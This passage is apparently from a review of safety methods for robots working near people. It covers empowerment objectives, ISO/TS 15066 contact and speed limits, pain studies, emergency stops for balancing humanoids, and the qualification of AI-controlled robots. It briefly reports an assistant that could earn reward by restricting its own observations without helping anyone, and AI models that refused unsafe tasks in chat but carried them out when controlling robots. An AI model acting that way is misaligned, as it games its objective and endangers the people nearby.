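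The protection weakens as the group grows. With three people, the sum starts at 1.5. Taking one person's last bit and raising the other two to 3 bits each lowers the sum to 1 + ⅛ + ⅛ = 1.25, so the robot would prefer this change. To protect one person against any gain to 100 others who also start with 1 bit, ξ would have to be at least 6.7. So the designer has to decide how many people's gains may outweigh one person's loss. Heitzig and Potham have not yet published a test of the formula with several people.

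### The description of the world brings the body back in

Every measure in this section counts or compares outcomes, so its result depends on which outcomes the robot's model distinguishes. Suppose a robot has to park in front of either a kitchen door or a bedroom door, and the person could otherwise reach two places in the kitchen or four in the bedroom. Robot D, with its scanner at ankle height, can represent only the person's location. A second robot has a camera and can also represent whether each of two kitchen cupboards is open, so it counts eight kitchen outcomes instead of two.

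| | Person's empowerment if the robot blocks the kitchen | Person's empowerment if the robot blocks the bedroom |
|---|---|---|
| Robot D's model | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Camera robot's model | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Robot D would block the kitchen and the camera robot would block the bedroom, although they use the same formula in the same home. Neither choice necessarily matches what the person cares about. The person may want to get into the bedroom because their medicine is there, but neither robot's model includes the medicine.

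The published tests made similar choices. Yang and colleagues counted only where the user or bystander stood after three steps, and the Lunar Lander proxy used only the lander's final position. Measuring only position is reasonable in a grid or a game, but in a home it would miss many injuries, as it did in Salge and Polani's simulations.

Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the list of possible goals from what language models have learned about the world and people in general. If robots shared this list, what counts as a goal would not depend on each robot's sensors. Robot D's list would then include opening cupboards, though the robot still could not tell whether it had made one harder to open. Heitzig and Potham also warn that errors in the world model, its level of detail or the choice of goals could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the robot overestimates how much power people have.

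Learning the description from data does not fully solve the problem either. Myers and colleagues' method assumes that the assistant and the person perceive the same states. They caution that an assistant able to restrict its own observations might find ways to earn reward without helping anyone.

### One formula in four simulated bodies

None of these later experiments used a physical robot, and none of the studies reviewed here transferred a measure from one physical robot to another. Yang and colleagues came closest, because they gave simulated assistants four different sets of abilities. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander across 100 layouts for each body.

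| Assistant's abilities | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body and can push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Has a body and can push or pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Has no body and can move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, can move any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The empowerment formula worked in all four cases without changes, which supports Salge and Polani's claim that engineers need not redefine it for each body. But its effect on the bystander varied in ways that no one could have predicted from testing only the pushing robot. An assistant that could move any box did less harm than one that had to stand next to a box to move it, perhaps because it had more ways to help the user and did not take up space. The power to freeze people made little difference under one objective and a large difference under the other.

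Yang and colleagues trained a new policy for every layout, so the learned behaviour did not transfer. There is also no evidence that the weights would transfer. Du and colleagues tried values of c from 0.00001 to 10 before choosing 0.001 for the lander, and a machine with different movements would probably need a new search.

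## Contact limits derived from the human body

Empowerment and related measures can miss an injury that leaves a person free to move about. Standards for factory robots address injury more directly by limiting how hard a robot may hit or squeeze each part of the body. ISO/TS 15066 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2016), a technical specification for industrial robots that work among people, sets such limits. For example, a robot may press on a trapped person's chest with up to 140 newtons (N), about the weight of a 14 kg suitcase, but on their face with only 65 N.

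Each limit applies to a region of the human body, whatever the kind of robot. A controller can follow it without understanding language, because it only has to keep a number below the limit. The table gives figures for five of the twelve regions listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023). Stiffness is how strongly the region resists compression, and effective mass is how much of the body's mass a blow has to move.

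| Body region | Limit if trapped | Limit for a brief impact | Stiffness | Effective mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg |
| Lower arms and wrists | 160 N | 320 N | 40 N/mm | 2 kg |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N | 50 N/mm | 75 kg |

The specification doubles the limit for impacts that last less than half a second and leave the person free to recoil, except on the skull, forehead and face. It also limits pressure, which matters when the robot touches someone with a small surface.

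Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for installing industrial robots, includes these limits unchanged in an annex. The new edition also no longer uses the term "collaborative" for robots themselves, only for complete applications. This makes sense because an arm that is harmless when holding a sponge may be dangerous when holding a chisel.

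### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot has to limit its speed before contact, because by the time it measures how hard it has hit someone, that person may already be injured. Zanella and colleagues derive the speed limit from a model of two masses with a spring between them. The robot is a mass m_R moving at speed v, the body part is a mass m_H at rest, and the spring, of stiffness k, represents the soft tissue.

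On contact, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force peaks when both move at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, that speed is m_R·v/(m_R + m_H). The two masses then have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the impact, and the difference is in the spring:

energy in the spring = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_H + 1/m_R

A spring that pushes back with force F holds F²/(2k) of energy. Setting the two expressions equal gives the highest speed at which the force stays within the limit F:

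v = F/√(kμ)

What happens after the peak makes no difference, so the formula holds whether the robot bounces off or keeps moving with the person.

The remaining input is the robot's effective mass, which ISO/TS 15066 estimates as half the mass M of its moving parts plus its payload m_L:

m_R = M/2 + m_L

Halving makes rough sense for an arm bolted to a table, because the parts near the base hardly move.

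### The same chest limit for two arms

Suppose two robot arms, with effective masses of 2 kg and 15 kg, might each hit a person in the chest, where the force limit is 280 N. For the light arm, 1/μ = 1/40 + 1/2, so μ is 1.90 kg and the speed limit is 280/√(25,000 × 1.90), or 1.28 m/s. For the heavy arm, μ is 10.9 kg and the speed limit is 0.54 m/s.

| Robot's effective mass | Person free to recoil | Person trapped against a wall |
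|---|---|---|
| 2 kg | 1.28 m/s | 0.63 m/s |
| 15 kg | 0.54 m/s | 0.23 m/s |

At the speeds in the middle column, each arm transfers 1.57 joules to the chest. To apply the same rule to the heavier arm, the engineer only had to supply its mass.

The last column follows a recommendation from Zanella and colleagues. A chest with a wall behind it cannot give way, so they treat m_H as infinite, which makes μ equal to m_R, and use the lower force limit. The specification lowers only the force limit and keeps the ordinary value of m_H. The two methods differ little for the chest but greatly for a hand, which has an effective mass of only 0.6 kg. For a trapped hand and the 15 kg arm, the specification's method allows 0.67 m/s and the stricter one allows 0.13 m/s.

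### The cost of not knowing what the robot will hit

A robot can use the chest limit only if it can tell that it might hit a chest. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka Panda, a light seven-jointed arm, across its workspace. The average limit was about 1.5 m/s for the chest and 0.22 m/s for the face if the person could recoil. The robot had to keep to 0.10 m/s if it used the half-mass estimate and could not tell which part of the body was at risk or whether the person might be trapped.

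*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes a simpler rule, the reduced-speed mode in the final draft of the new ISO 10218-2, which treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. The rule can be applied without knowing the masses or the body region involved, but it is hard to reconcile with the limit for the face. By the formula, the 15 kg arm could approach a face at no more than 0.13 m/s, even if the person is free to recoil.

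The same paper criticises most methods of limiting contact force because they assume that a collision is always possible, which keeps the robot slow even when nobody is near. Some researchers therefore make the robot switch between contact limits and a required distance, depending on how close the person is. The robot then needs sensors that detect people reliably.

### How researchers measured pain

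The limits are based largely on studies of when people begin to feel pain. *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, from the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV), describes a literature search for injury data, followed by new measurements. A team at the University of Mainz pressed a small probe against 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each place began to hurt. The team only pressed slowly, so the limits for brief impacts relied on an estimated factor of two.

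*Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) reports later tests by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, with 112 volunteers and about 29,000 results. To test slow pressing, a supervisor turned a crank that pushed a rod against the volunteer, who released it with a switch at the first slight pain. To test impacts, a pendulum of about 6 or 16 kg struck the volunteer a little faster each time until they said "stop". Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before a blow. Physicians ruled out tests on the neck muscle because a load there might make someone lose consciousness.

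The table compares the standard's limits with the forces at which blunt impacts began to hurt.

| Place struck | Standard's limit | Half of the results were below | Three quarters were below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone | 280 N | 68 N | 111 N |
| Abdominal muscle | 220 N | 51 N | 82 N |
| Forearm muscle | 320 N | 130 N | 173 N |
| Palm of the weaker hand | 280 N | 236 N | 364 N |
| Middle of the shin | 260 N | 202 N | 268 N |

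For the breastbone and abdomen, even the highest results (240 N and 183 N) were below the ISO/TS 15066 limits. A blow at the limit would probably have hurt most of these volunteers, though not necessarily injured them, since they stopped at the first slight pain and none of the tests led to an insurance payment. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* explains that the standard is meant to keep contacts below the onset of pain. Its limits for the trunk seem too high to do that.

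The factor of two is also only a rough average. In Behrens and Pliske's results, the average force at which an impact hurt ranged from 1.2 times (upper arm) to 2.7 times (finger joint) the force at which a slow press hurt. They describe most of the 2016 limits as provisional, and ISO expected the values to change in later editions. According to DGUV, the newer results have gone to the standards committees for the next revision.

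People's pain thresholds also vary too widely for a single limit to reflect. A slow press on the breastbone began to hurt at forces from 10 N to 158 N, depending on the person. The volunteers were all of working age, and physicians had excluded anyone with a medical condition that might cause complications. Two Korean studies tested only men. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) tested 90, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) tested 40. There is much less evidence for the people a robot would meet in a care home or a nursery.

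### Comparing the formula with real arms

Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, checked the formula on four commercial arms. They focused on a case that the specification defines inconsistently, in which a robot pins someone's hand, senses the contact and backs away at once. The contact is brief, but the hand cannot recoil. Treating the hand as free gives a speed limit of about 1.25 m/s. Kirschner and colleagues did not test that speed because they expected it to produce more than 500 N, the most their measuring device could take.

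Treating the hand as immovable lowered the speeds to between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s. The force should have been 280 N, but one arm, the Techman TM5, produced 427 N close to its base and 292 N further out at the same speed. Even when the Franka arm's effective mass was calculated from a full model of its dynamics, the measured force reached 413 N. For a person's back, the formula usually overestimated the force. It predicted 420 N for the TM5, which produced 311 N and 246 N.

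The model leaves out how quickly an arm senses contact and how far it travels before it stops, and both depend on the machine. Kirschner and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the forces for this kind of contact. They estimate that checking three contact points and two body parts takes just over five hours, and an engineer has to repeat the check whenever the robot's work area changes. To shorten the check, they propose a map for each model of robot that shows the expected force at different positions and speeds. ISO's *Robotics* (2023) sets out methods for measuring such forces and pressures.

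Even the half-mass estimate can differ between papers. For the UR10e, another common arm, Kirschner and colleagues used an effective mass of 10.9 kg, based on the manufacturer's data. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) put the moving mass of the same model at about 30 kg, which gives an effective mass of 15 kg. With a 280 N force limit, the speed limits in that paper were 0.26 m/s for the UR10e and 0.32 m/s for a lighter KUKA arm.

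### From pain to injury

Regulators usually want to know how badly a robot might injure someone, which a pain threshold does not measure. Zanella and colleagues defend using pain as a cautious substitute, assuming that a contact too weak to hurt is also too weak to injure. This is plausible for healthy adults but less certain for people with fragile bones or numb skin, whom the pain studies did not include.

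Injury is harder to study because researchers cannot ethically injure volunteers. They have relied on dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which provide more information about fractures than about bruises. Borrowing from car safety has also led to mistakes. In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger describe two early robotics papers that used the wrong units for acceleration when calculating a standard index of head injury. The index raises acceleration to the power of 2.5, so the error would have made the result about 300 times too large.

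*On making robots understand safety* (2012), a later paper by Haddadin and others, relates injury directly to the robot's mass, its speed and the shape of the surface that hits the person. Kirschner and colleagues, who include Haddadin, prefer this approach because an engineer can control these properties more easily than the force of a collision.

The method runs on the robot as a program called the Safe Motion Unit, which *Expectable Motion Unit* (2021) describes. The program calculates the arm's effective mass in its current pose, then looks up a "safety curve" for the curvature of the part that might hit someone. The curve gives the highest safe speed for that mass, and the program slows the arm if the planned movement is faster. The curves come from injury data, so every robot can use the same ones, but each robot needs its own model to calculate its effective mass.

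An arm may be able to move faster if it changes its pose, because folding it differently can reduce the mass behind a blow in a given direction. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose a controller that makes an arm respond to a push as if it were lighter, and report higher permitted speeds in simulations of two arms. Relying on the controller without impact tests would be unwise, because it has very little time to react once a hard surface hits a hand.

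### Sharp edges and tools

The shape of the contact can matter more than its force. Zanella and colleagues give the example of a needle and a foam ball that deliver the same energy, but only the needle causes sharp pain. When pressure is the tighter limit, doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed. Behrens and Pliske explain that this gain stops once the area is so large that force becomes the tighter limit, so wider padding on an arm does not make every speed safe.

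ISO/TS 15066 has no limits for sharp contacts, only an instruction to avoid them. That is reasonable for the arm's own surface but of little use for a robot that cuts vegetables. Some researchers are collecting the missing data. *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects* (2024) covers hand injuries from such objects, and *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database* (2026) uses pig tissue to set thresholds for hands and fingers, including for contacts that drag across the skin. A robot that changes tools would have to change limits too, so it needs to identify what it is holding and which edge points towards the person.

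### Robots that are not fixed arms

Half the moving mass is a poor estimate of effective mass for a robot that drives or walks. When a 100 kg cart rolls towards someone, all of it moves at the same speed, so its effective mass is 100 kg. If an engineer entered 50 kg, the formula would give a speed limit of 0.13 m/s for contact with a trapped chest. The peak force at that speed would be about 198 N instead of 140 N. The formula also assumes that no outside force acts during the collision, so the peak would be higher still if the motors kept pushing.

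There is a more general way to calculate effective mass. For a contact in direction u,

1/m_R = uᵀ J M⁻¹ Jᵀ u

where the matrix M describes how the robot's mass resists movement at each joint, and J relates the movement of the joints to that of the point of contact. Both change with the robot's pose. For the Franka arm in Kirschner and colleagues' tests, this gave 2.9 kg, compared with 5.5 kg from the half-mass estimate. Zanella and colleagues warn that the half-mass estimate can also be too low in some poses, which makes the speed limit unsafe. In principle, an engineer could include a wheeled base or a pair of legs in M and J. A humanoid's effective mass would then depend on how it was standing and which feet were on the ground.

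ISO/TS 15066 covers only industrial robots, although ISO says its principles may be useful elsewhere. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the new edition of ISO 10218-2, does not cover sites open to the public or the movement of mobile platforms that carry an arm. The experiments described above used only robot arms, so they provide no direct evidence about mobile robots or humanoids.

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) sets out a broader model of contact that includes the robot's controller, surface shape and contact history as well as its mass. It cautions that any guarantee depends on the accuracy of the contact and injury models.

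A draft report, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), proposes contact limits for machines of every kind. It allows impacts of up to 44 N however often they occur, and up to 120 N if the same person is hit no more than once a day. The draft covers adults only and excludes sharp surfaces and any contact above the shoulders. ISO sent it back to the committee in February 2026.

### Harm that a contact limit cannot detect

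A robot can stay within every contact limit and still hurt someone. If it drops a 5 kg box from one metre, the box lands at about 4.4 m/s, several times faster than the formula allowed either arm to move. The robot's force sensors detect no contact with a person, because only the box has hit anyone. They would also miss the harm if the robot spilled hot soup on someone. A humanoid that loses its balance may also fall on someone while its arms are still.

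ISO's draft also excludes what happens after a contact, such as a fall or a heart attack. A gentle push on the chest that would be harmless on a flat floor may be fatal at the top of a staircase. *Expectable Motion Unit* addresses the related problem of robots startling people into sudden movements. When a person is within 30 cm, its program lowers the robot's speed to keep the estimated chance of such a movement below a set level, which was 15% in the test. It then applies the lower of this speed and the one from the Safe Motion Unit.

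Prolonged contact is another gap. Zanella and colleagues point out that current standards cover collisions, whereas a robot that helps carry a table or guides a patient's arm may press on the same muscles and joints all day. The person could develop a strain even if each press is well below the limit.

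## The emergency stop, balancing robots and the structure of safety standards

The most familiar safety rule for machinery is to cut the power when something goes wrong. It needs no forward model, no sensors and no definition of harm, and anyone who can reach the red button can apply it. The rule is the same for every robot. It works well on most factory machines, but a robot that needs power to stay upright may fall over when the power is cut.

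### Three ways to stop

The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 defines three stop categories. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, from a maker of factory arms, describes what each does to an arm:

- Category 0: The controller removes power immediately. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, so the arm may leave its planned path.
- Category 1: The arm uses its motors to slow down along the planned path. The controller removes power once the arm is still.
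- Category 2: The arm slows down under control and keeps its power, while a safety system monitors that it stays where it stopped.

If the arm is bolted to a table, all three kinds of stop normally leave it stationary. The time before power goes off in a category 1 stop depends on the machine, and is about a second in one ABB controller, according to the *Product manual*.

How far a wheeled robot travels after its motors are switched off depends on what slows it. A cart moving at 1 m/s that brakes at 1 m/s² travels half a metre. If it has no brakes and friction slows it at 0.2 m/s², it rolls 2.5 m, and on a ramp it might not stop at all. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns users to keep everyone out of the area while a machine coasts to a stop.

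A two-legged robot, or biped, cannot balance itself once its power is off. Brakes on the joints do not solve this, because a biped can still topple with its joints locked.

| | Fixed arm | Four-wheeled base | Biped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | Stops quickly, perhaps off its path | Stops if it has brakes, otherwise coasts | Probably falls |
| Category 1 | Stops on its path, then loses power | Slows under control, then loses power | Falls unless it first reaches a pose that needs no power, such as sitting |
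| Category 2 | Holds its position | Holds its position | Can stay standing, but has to keep correcting its balance |

Category 2 looks like the best choice for a standing biped, but according to *Stop Category*, a glossary from the sensor manufacturer wenglor, designers may not use it for emergency stops. That leaves category 1, and a robot in mid-stride with a box in its arms may need more than a second to sit down. Category 2 monitoring would also need changes for a biped, because a safety system that requires the robot to stay exactly where it stopped would treat a small step to recover from a push as a fault.

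The two groups of robots differ in whether they need power to stay upright, not in whether they have legs. A robot that balances on two wheels also falls without power, whereas a humanoid upper body on a wide four-wheeled base may be as stable as a cart.

### The force of a fall

The Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, an engineering association, examined this problem in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), a report co-written by the group's lead, Aaron Prather. It gives the average height of current humanoids as 163 cm and the average weight as 66 kg. Nearly all have hard outer surfaces of metal, carbon fibre or plastic. If one collapses, it could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

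A simple model gives an idea of the forces involved. Treat the robot as a uniform rigid rod of length L and mass m that tips over about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, so the fall releases

energy = mgL/2 = 66 × 9.81 × 0.815, or about 530 joules.

All of this becomes rotation, and the top of the rod reaches the floor at

speed = √(3gL) = √(3 × 9.81 × 1.63), or about 6.9 m/s.

The arms in the earlier contact example could transfer only 1.57 joules to someone's chest. A person under a falling humanoid would absorb only part of the 530 joules, but a small fraction would be enough to exceed that figure. If the rod starts from rest with a lean of 5°, the fall takes about 1.2 seconds. A real humanoid might crumple at the knees and land more gently, or be carrying something heavy and land harder.

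Measurements would be better than this estimate, but in the report's chapter on stability, Ben Beiter and colleagues give no figures for how often humanoids fall or how hard they land. They note that nobody had yet published a standard test method specifically for humanoids. They propose a test in which someone knocks the robot off balance, then records the impact forces, the robot's final pose, and how quickly and how often it recovers.

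### The rule behind the red button

ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015), the emergency-stop standard, requires the emergency stop to halt hazardous movements "in an appropriate manner", without creating additional hazards and without any further intervention. It leaves designers to choose the stop category, how quickly the machine slows down and whether it needs a set shutdown sequence, instead of simply requiring them to cut the power. The standard also exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

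This version of the rule applies to a biped as well as an arm. "Cut the power" fails because it prescribes a method that works only if the machine is safe without power. Even a fixed arm can be unsafe without power. If it holds a steel plate with an electromagnet, cutting all the power drops the plate, so a note in ISO 13850 allows equipment such as magnetic chucks to keep running.

It is still difficult for a biped to meet the requirement that people be able to decide to use the emergency stop without considering its effects. The requirement is sensible because someone who sees a colleague in danger has no time to think about stop categories. But a category 0 stop could drop a humanoid onto a child it was leaning over. To avoid this, the person at the button would have to check where the robot was likely to fall, or the designer would have to give the robot a way to get down safely by itself.

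Under ISO 13850, a manufacturer cannot use an emergency stop as a substitute for guards or other safety functions. The standard also requires the stop to override the machine's other functions and remain in force until someone resets it. A humanoid that sat down in response to the button would therefore have to stay down, even if its control policy output commands to continue the task.

### General standards and standards for one machine

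Standards for machinery have three tiers, which divide general rules from rules for particular machines:

- Type A standards set out concepts and design principles for all machinery. ISO 12100 is the main example. It guides designers through a risk assessment, in which they identify the hazards, estimate the risks and decide how to reduce them.
- Type B standards cover one aspect of safety, such as noise or safe distances, or one kind of safeguard, such as guards or two-handed controls. ISO 13850 belongs here because many kinds of machine have an emergency stop.
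- Type C standards give detailed requirements for one machine or group of machines. ISO 10218, for industrial robots, is an example.

A type C standard takes precedence over a type A or B standard when they differ. A committee that knows a particular machine can therefore replace a general requirement that does not suit it. For a biped, the committee could specify when the robot may keep its power during a stop and what pose it must reach before losing power.

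The arrangement works less well for a machine that has no type C standard. Its manufacturer still has ISO 12100, which requires a risk assessment for any machine, but has to work out the details alone. Borrowing from another type C standard is risky because its requirements may depend on unstated assumptions about the robot's body. The IEEE study group found that specialised robot standards generally assume a fixed or statically stable base. Braking every joint and switching off the power conventionally puts such a robot in a safe state.

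The group found one standard whose scope does not exclude legged robots, the American R15.08-1 for industrial mobile robots. It requires a robot to remain stable as it travels, but covers only tipping caused by a load that is too heavy or too far from the base. ISO 13482, for personal care robots, refers to stability tests for wheelchairs. A wheelchair cannot take a step to recover its balance, so those tests would not cover stepping, which is the main way a biped avoids falling, or the ways a step can fail.

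### A standard for robots that have to balance

ISO is preparing a standard, ISO 25785-1, that could fill this gap for factories. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition includes bipeds, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels, with any number of arms. It depends on how a robot behaves without power, which is what matters for an emergency stop.

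By June 2026, the document was a committee draft, and ISO had begun consulting the committee on it. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, from Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the working group, dates the start of development to July 2025 and gives a three-year timeline, which would put publication around the middle of 2028. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that a project to adopt the document as a European standard began in January 2026.

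The draft covers only some of the robots that fit its definition of a balancing robot. It applies to workplaces that bar or restrict public access, so it would not cover a humanoid in a home, shop or hospital ward open to visitors. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under a person's control, robots that people ride or wear, and hazards from loads such as acids or molten metal. A second part will cover how companies integrate these robots into a particular application.

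A separate draft covers industrial mobile robots in general, but ISO excludes balancing robots from it. Replacing a humanoid's four-wheeled base with legs would therefore move the robot from one standard to the other, even if its arms, sensors and software stayed the same.

### What the IEEE group found

According to Prather in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, the study group worked for 18 months and produced a plan for future standards rather than a standard. It counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies. It recommends work on how to classify humanoids, how to measure their stability, and how they should interact with people. It considers stability the most urgent because safety concerns about falls are a main barrier to using humanoids near people.

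The group's most important technical point is about how engineers measure reliability. Safety standards usually rate a protective function by its probability of a dangerous failure per hour. The highest-risk functions of an industrial robot normally have to reach "performance level d", which allows less than one such failure in a million hours. This measure suits a circuit that cuts power when someone opens a gate, because the circuit either works or has failed.

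A biped whose motors, sensors and software all work as designed can still fall if it slips on a wet floor or is pushed too hard to recover. The group therefore recommends measuring how often the robot succeeds at a given behaviour under given conditions, as well as how often its components fail. It points to an approach from self-driving cars, in which engineers look for situations where a system works as designed but its design is inadequate.

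A biped's attempt to avoid a fall can also create a hazard. The robot may swing an arm or step suddenly to regain its balance, and hit someone who would otherwise have been safe. Safety standards typically forbid new hazards during a stop. Applied strictly, this rule would forbid some movements that prevent a worse accident, so a standard for balancing robots has to give designers a way to compare the risk of a recovery movement with the risk of a fall.

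The group suggests tests of standing, walking, carrying and handling objects, with pushes or uneven ground to make them harder. With a standing robot, for example, a tester would measure the strongest push it can withstand, how far it sways and how long it takes to recover. These tests could compare robots with different bodies, but there are too many combinations of task, floor and disturbance to test them all. The group cautions that nobody has proved that a humanoid will do well at work that combines these tasks just because it does well on each test separately.

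### Keeping people out of the way of a fall

The study group describes one way to protect people until better tests exist. The robot would treat the area it could fall into as a safety zone, for instance a circle with a radius equal to its height. If a person approached, the robot would put both feet on the ground, stay nearly motionless and choose a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. The group offers this as an example of what a standard might need to cover and does not propose the exact design.

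For the average humanoid, the circle would be almost 3.3 m across, which is wider than most corridors in a home. It may still be too small for someone who is moving. In the rod model, the fall takes 1.2 seconds, so a person who walks towards the robot at 1 m/s and does not react covers 1.2 m during the fall. They would stay out of reach only if they were at least 2.8 m away when the robot started to fall. Choosing the direction of a fall also works only if one direction is clear, and a robot in a queue may have people on both sides.

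The rule "Keep people out of the area into which the robot could fall" applies to any robot body, but the size of the area depends on the robot's height and balance. A fixed arm needs room to swing but not to fall. A shorter humanoid would need a smaller circle, so reducing a robot's height can improve safety more than better warning lights. The group also mentions soft surfaces, a low centre of gravity, airbags, and overhead gantries in hazardous areas. If a gantry held the robot up, cutting the power would be safe again.

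### The EU Machinery Regulation

Standards are usually voluntary, but European law sets requirements that manufacturers must meet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006 on 20 January 2027. A correction listed by the consultancy IBF Solutions changed this date from 14 January.

The regulation requires machinery to meet health and safety requirements before it goes on the EU market or into service. An annex covers emergency stops, power supply failure and loss of stability in separate sections. In a biped the three are linked, because losing power can stop its motors and make it fall. Mondo Macchina's *Agricultural machinery, the novelties of EU regulation* lists new or amended requirements on control systems, protection against tampering, autonomous mobile machines and their supervisory function.

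The law leaves most of the technical detail to European standards, according to EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work. If ISO 25785-1 takes until the middle of 2028, humanoid manufacturers will have to comply with the regulation for about 18 months without a dedicated standard for industrial robots that balance. They can still use ISO 12100 and the type B standards, but they will have to justify more of their choices themselves.

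The rules for the AI in these machines also changed in 2026, when lawmakers removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk requirements of the EU's AI Act. They did this to avoid overlap with the Machinery Regulation, since a vision system that detects people could have come under both. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the delay because, until then, machinery law has no equivalent AI-specific requirements on matters such as data governance. A learned controller that keeps a humanoid upright could enter service during this period.

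The regulation also clarifies what counts as a "substantial modification" of a machine. The 2021 proposal for the law, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*, referred to modifications "by physical or digital means". This wording makes sense for robots because new software can change what a robot does as much as a new arm can.

### What has to be proved again on another robot

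David Reichwein, an engineer with a background in industrial control systems, argues in *The Qualification Doesn't Transfer* (2026) that safety evidence does not move between robots as easily as software does. He writes, "Weights are portable. Qualification is not." Weights are the numbers a neural network learns in training, and qualification is the process of showing that a particular machine is safe enough for its use.

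His example is Gemini Robotics 2, where one set of weights controls a humanoid with either of two kinds of hand, as well as a fixed platform with two arms. He counts these as three machines because they differ in their contact forces, the places where they can trap a finger and the ways they can fail. A new hand changes the forces and therefore the analysis of trapping hazards, which may then change the guards and the timing of the emergency stop.

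Reichwein runs a company that works on this problem and has patent applications in the field, so he has a commercial interest in the conclusion. He also described ISO 25785-1 as a working draft on 30 July 2026, although it had already become a committee draft. But the standards support his main point. ISO 10218-1 treats an industrial robot as an incomplete machine (ISO, 2025), which implies that someone has to assess the finished installation with its tool, workpiece and surroundings.

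His claim is too broad if it means that none of the evidence carries over. Kim and colleagues suggest in their June 2026 survey that semantic cautions may transfer more readily than geometric or contact claims. They also distinguish three kinds of evidence: formal guarantees, statistical support and empirical results. A mathematical proof about a safety filter may remain valid for a new robot, but only if the robot moves as the proof assumes. A measured failure rate applies to the robots and conditions tested, and may be different for a new body. A finding that a model recognises a hot hob in a photograph may need little more than a check with the new robot's camera.

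The following table gives one way to divide the work for some common changes.

| Change | Evidence that may still apply | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| A new gripper on the same arm | Recognition of hazardous objects | Contact forces, sharp edges, places to trap a finger, and whether the gripper keeps its load without power |
| The same arm on a wheeled base | Shape and grip of the hand | Effective mass, stopping distance, and tipping with the arm outstretched |
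| The same upper body on legs instead of wheels | Recognition of hazardous objects, places to trap a finger in the hand | Every safeguard that relies on cutting power, and the area the robot could fall into |
| New weights on the same robot | Strength of the structure, performance of the brakes | Which movements the policy chooses, and how often it loses balance |

The last row shows that qualification depends on the software as well as the body. A humanoid could fall less often than another of the same model if it had a better balance policy. Even hazard recognition needs some retesting with the robot in motion, since AI models that refused an unsafe task in chat have carried it out when controlling a robot. Kim and colleagues list "embodiment-aware revalidation" as a research direction, so engineers do not yet have an agreed method for deciding which checks to repeat.

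### The cost of requalifying every robot

The contact checks that Kirschner and colleagues recommend would take just over five hours per machine, or about two working days for the three Gemini machines. Skipping them to save time would be hard to justify.

Rare failures take much longer to rule out by testing. If a robot runs for T hours without a fall, and its rate of falling is constant, the 95% upper confidence limit on that rate is about 3/T falls per hour. To show that the robot falls less than once in 1,000 hours, a company would need about 3,000 hours without a fall. Ten robots running for 20 hours a day could do this in 15 days. To show less than one fall in a million hours, the company would need about three million hours without a fall, or about 340 years of continuous operation by one robot. Nobody could repeat that test for every new hand or software update.

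Reichwein would rely less on success rates and more on limiting the consequences of failure. He would rather deploy a picking robot that succeeds 97% of the time and never crushes a hand than one that succeeds 99.9% of the time and occasionally does something irreversible. He wants a simple layer that blocks dangerous movements using fixed limits rather than an AI model's judgement. Engineers could then check all of this layer's behaviour in advance, whatever policy was running above it.

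This argument works well for a fixed arm. Such a layer can reliably bring the arm to a safe state by stopping it, so the layer needs requalification mainly when the arm, tool or workplace changes. A biped is harder because the layer cannot make it safe just by stopping it. The robot has to keep balancing or lower itself to the ground, and both take sensing, prediction and control that are too complex for a short list of fixed responses. The same difficulty affects the fallback controllers that software filters use to bring a robot to safety.

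A company could avoid this problem by keeping people out of the area where the robot might fall. Cutting the power might then damage the robot, but the robot would not fall on anyone. The company would have to prove that the barrier and its sensors worked, which is much easier than proving that the robot would never fall. It could reuse most of that evidence when it changed the policy, as long as the new robot was no taller and could not throw objects over the barrier or break through it.

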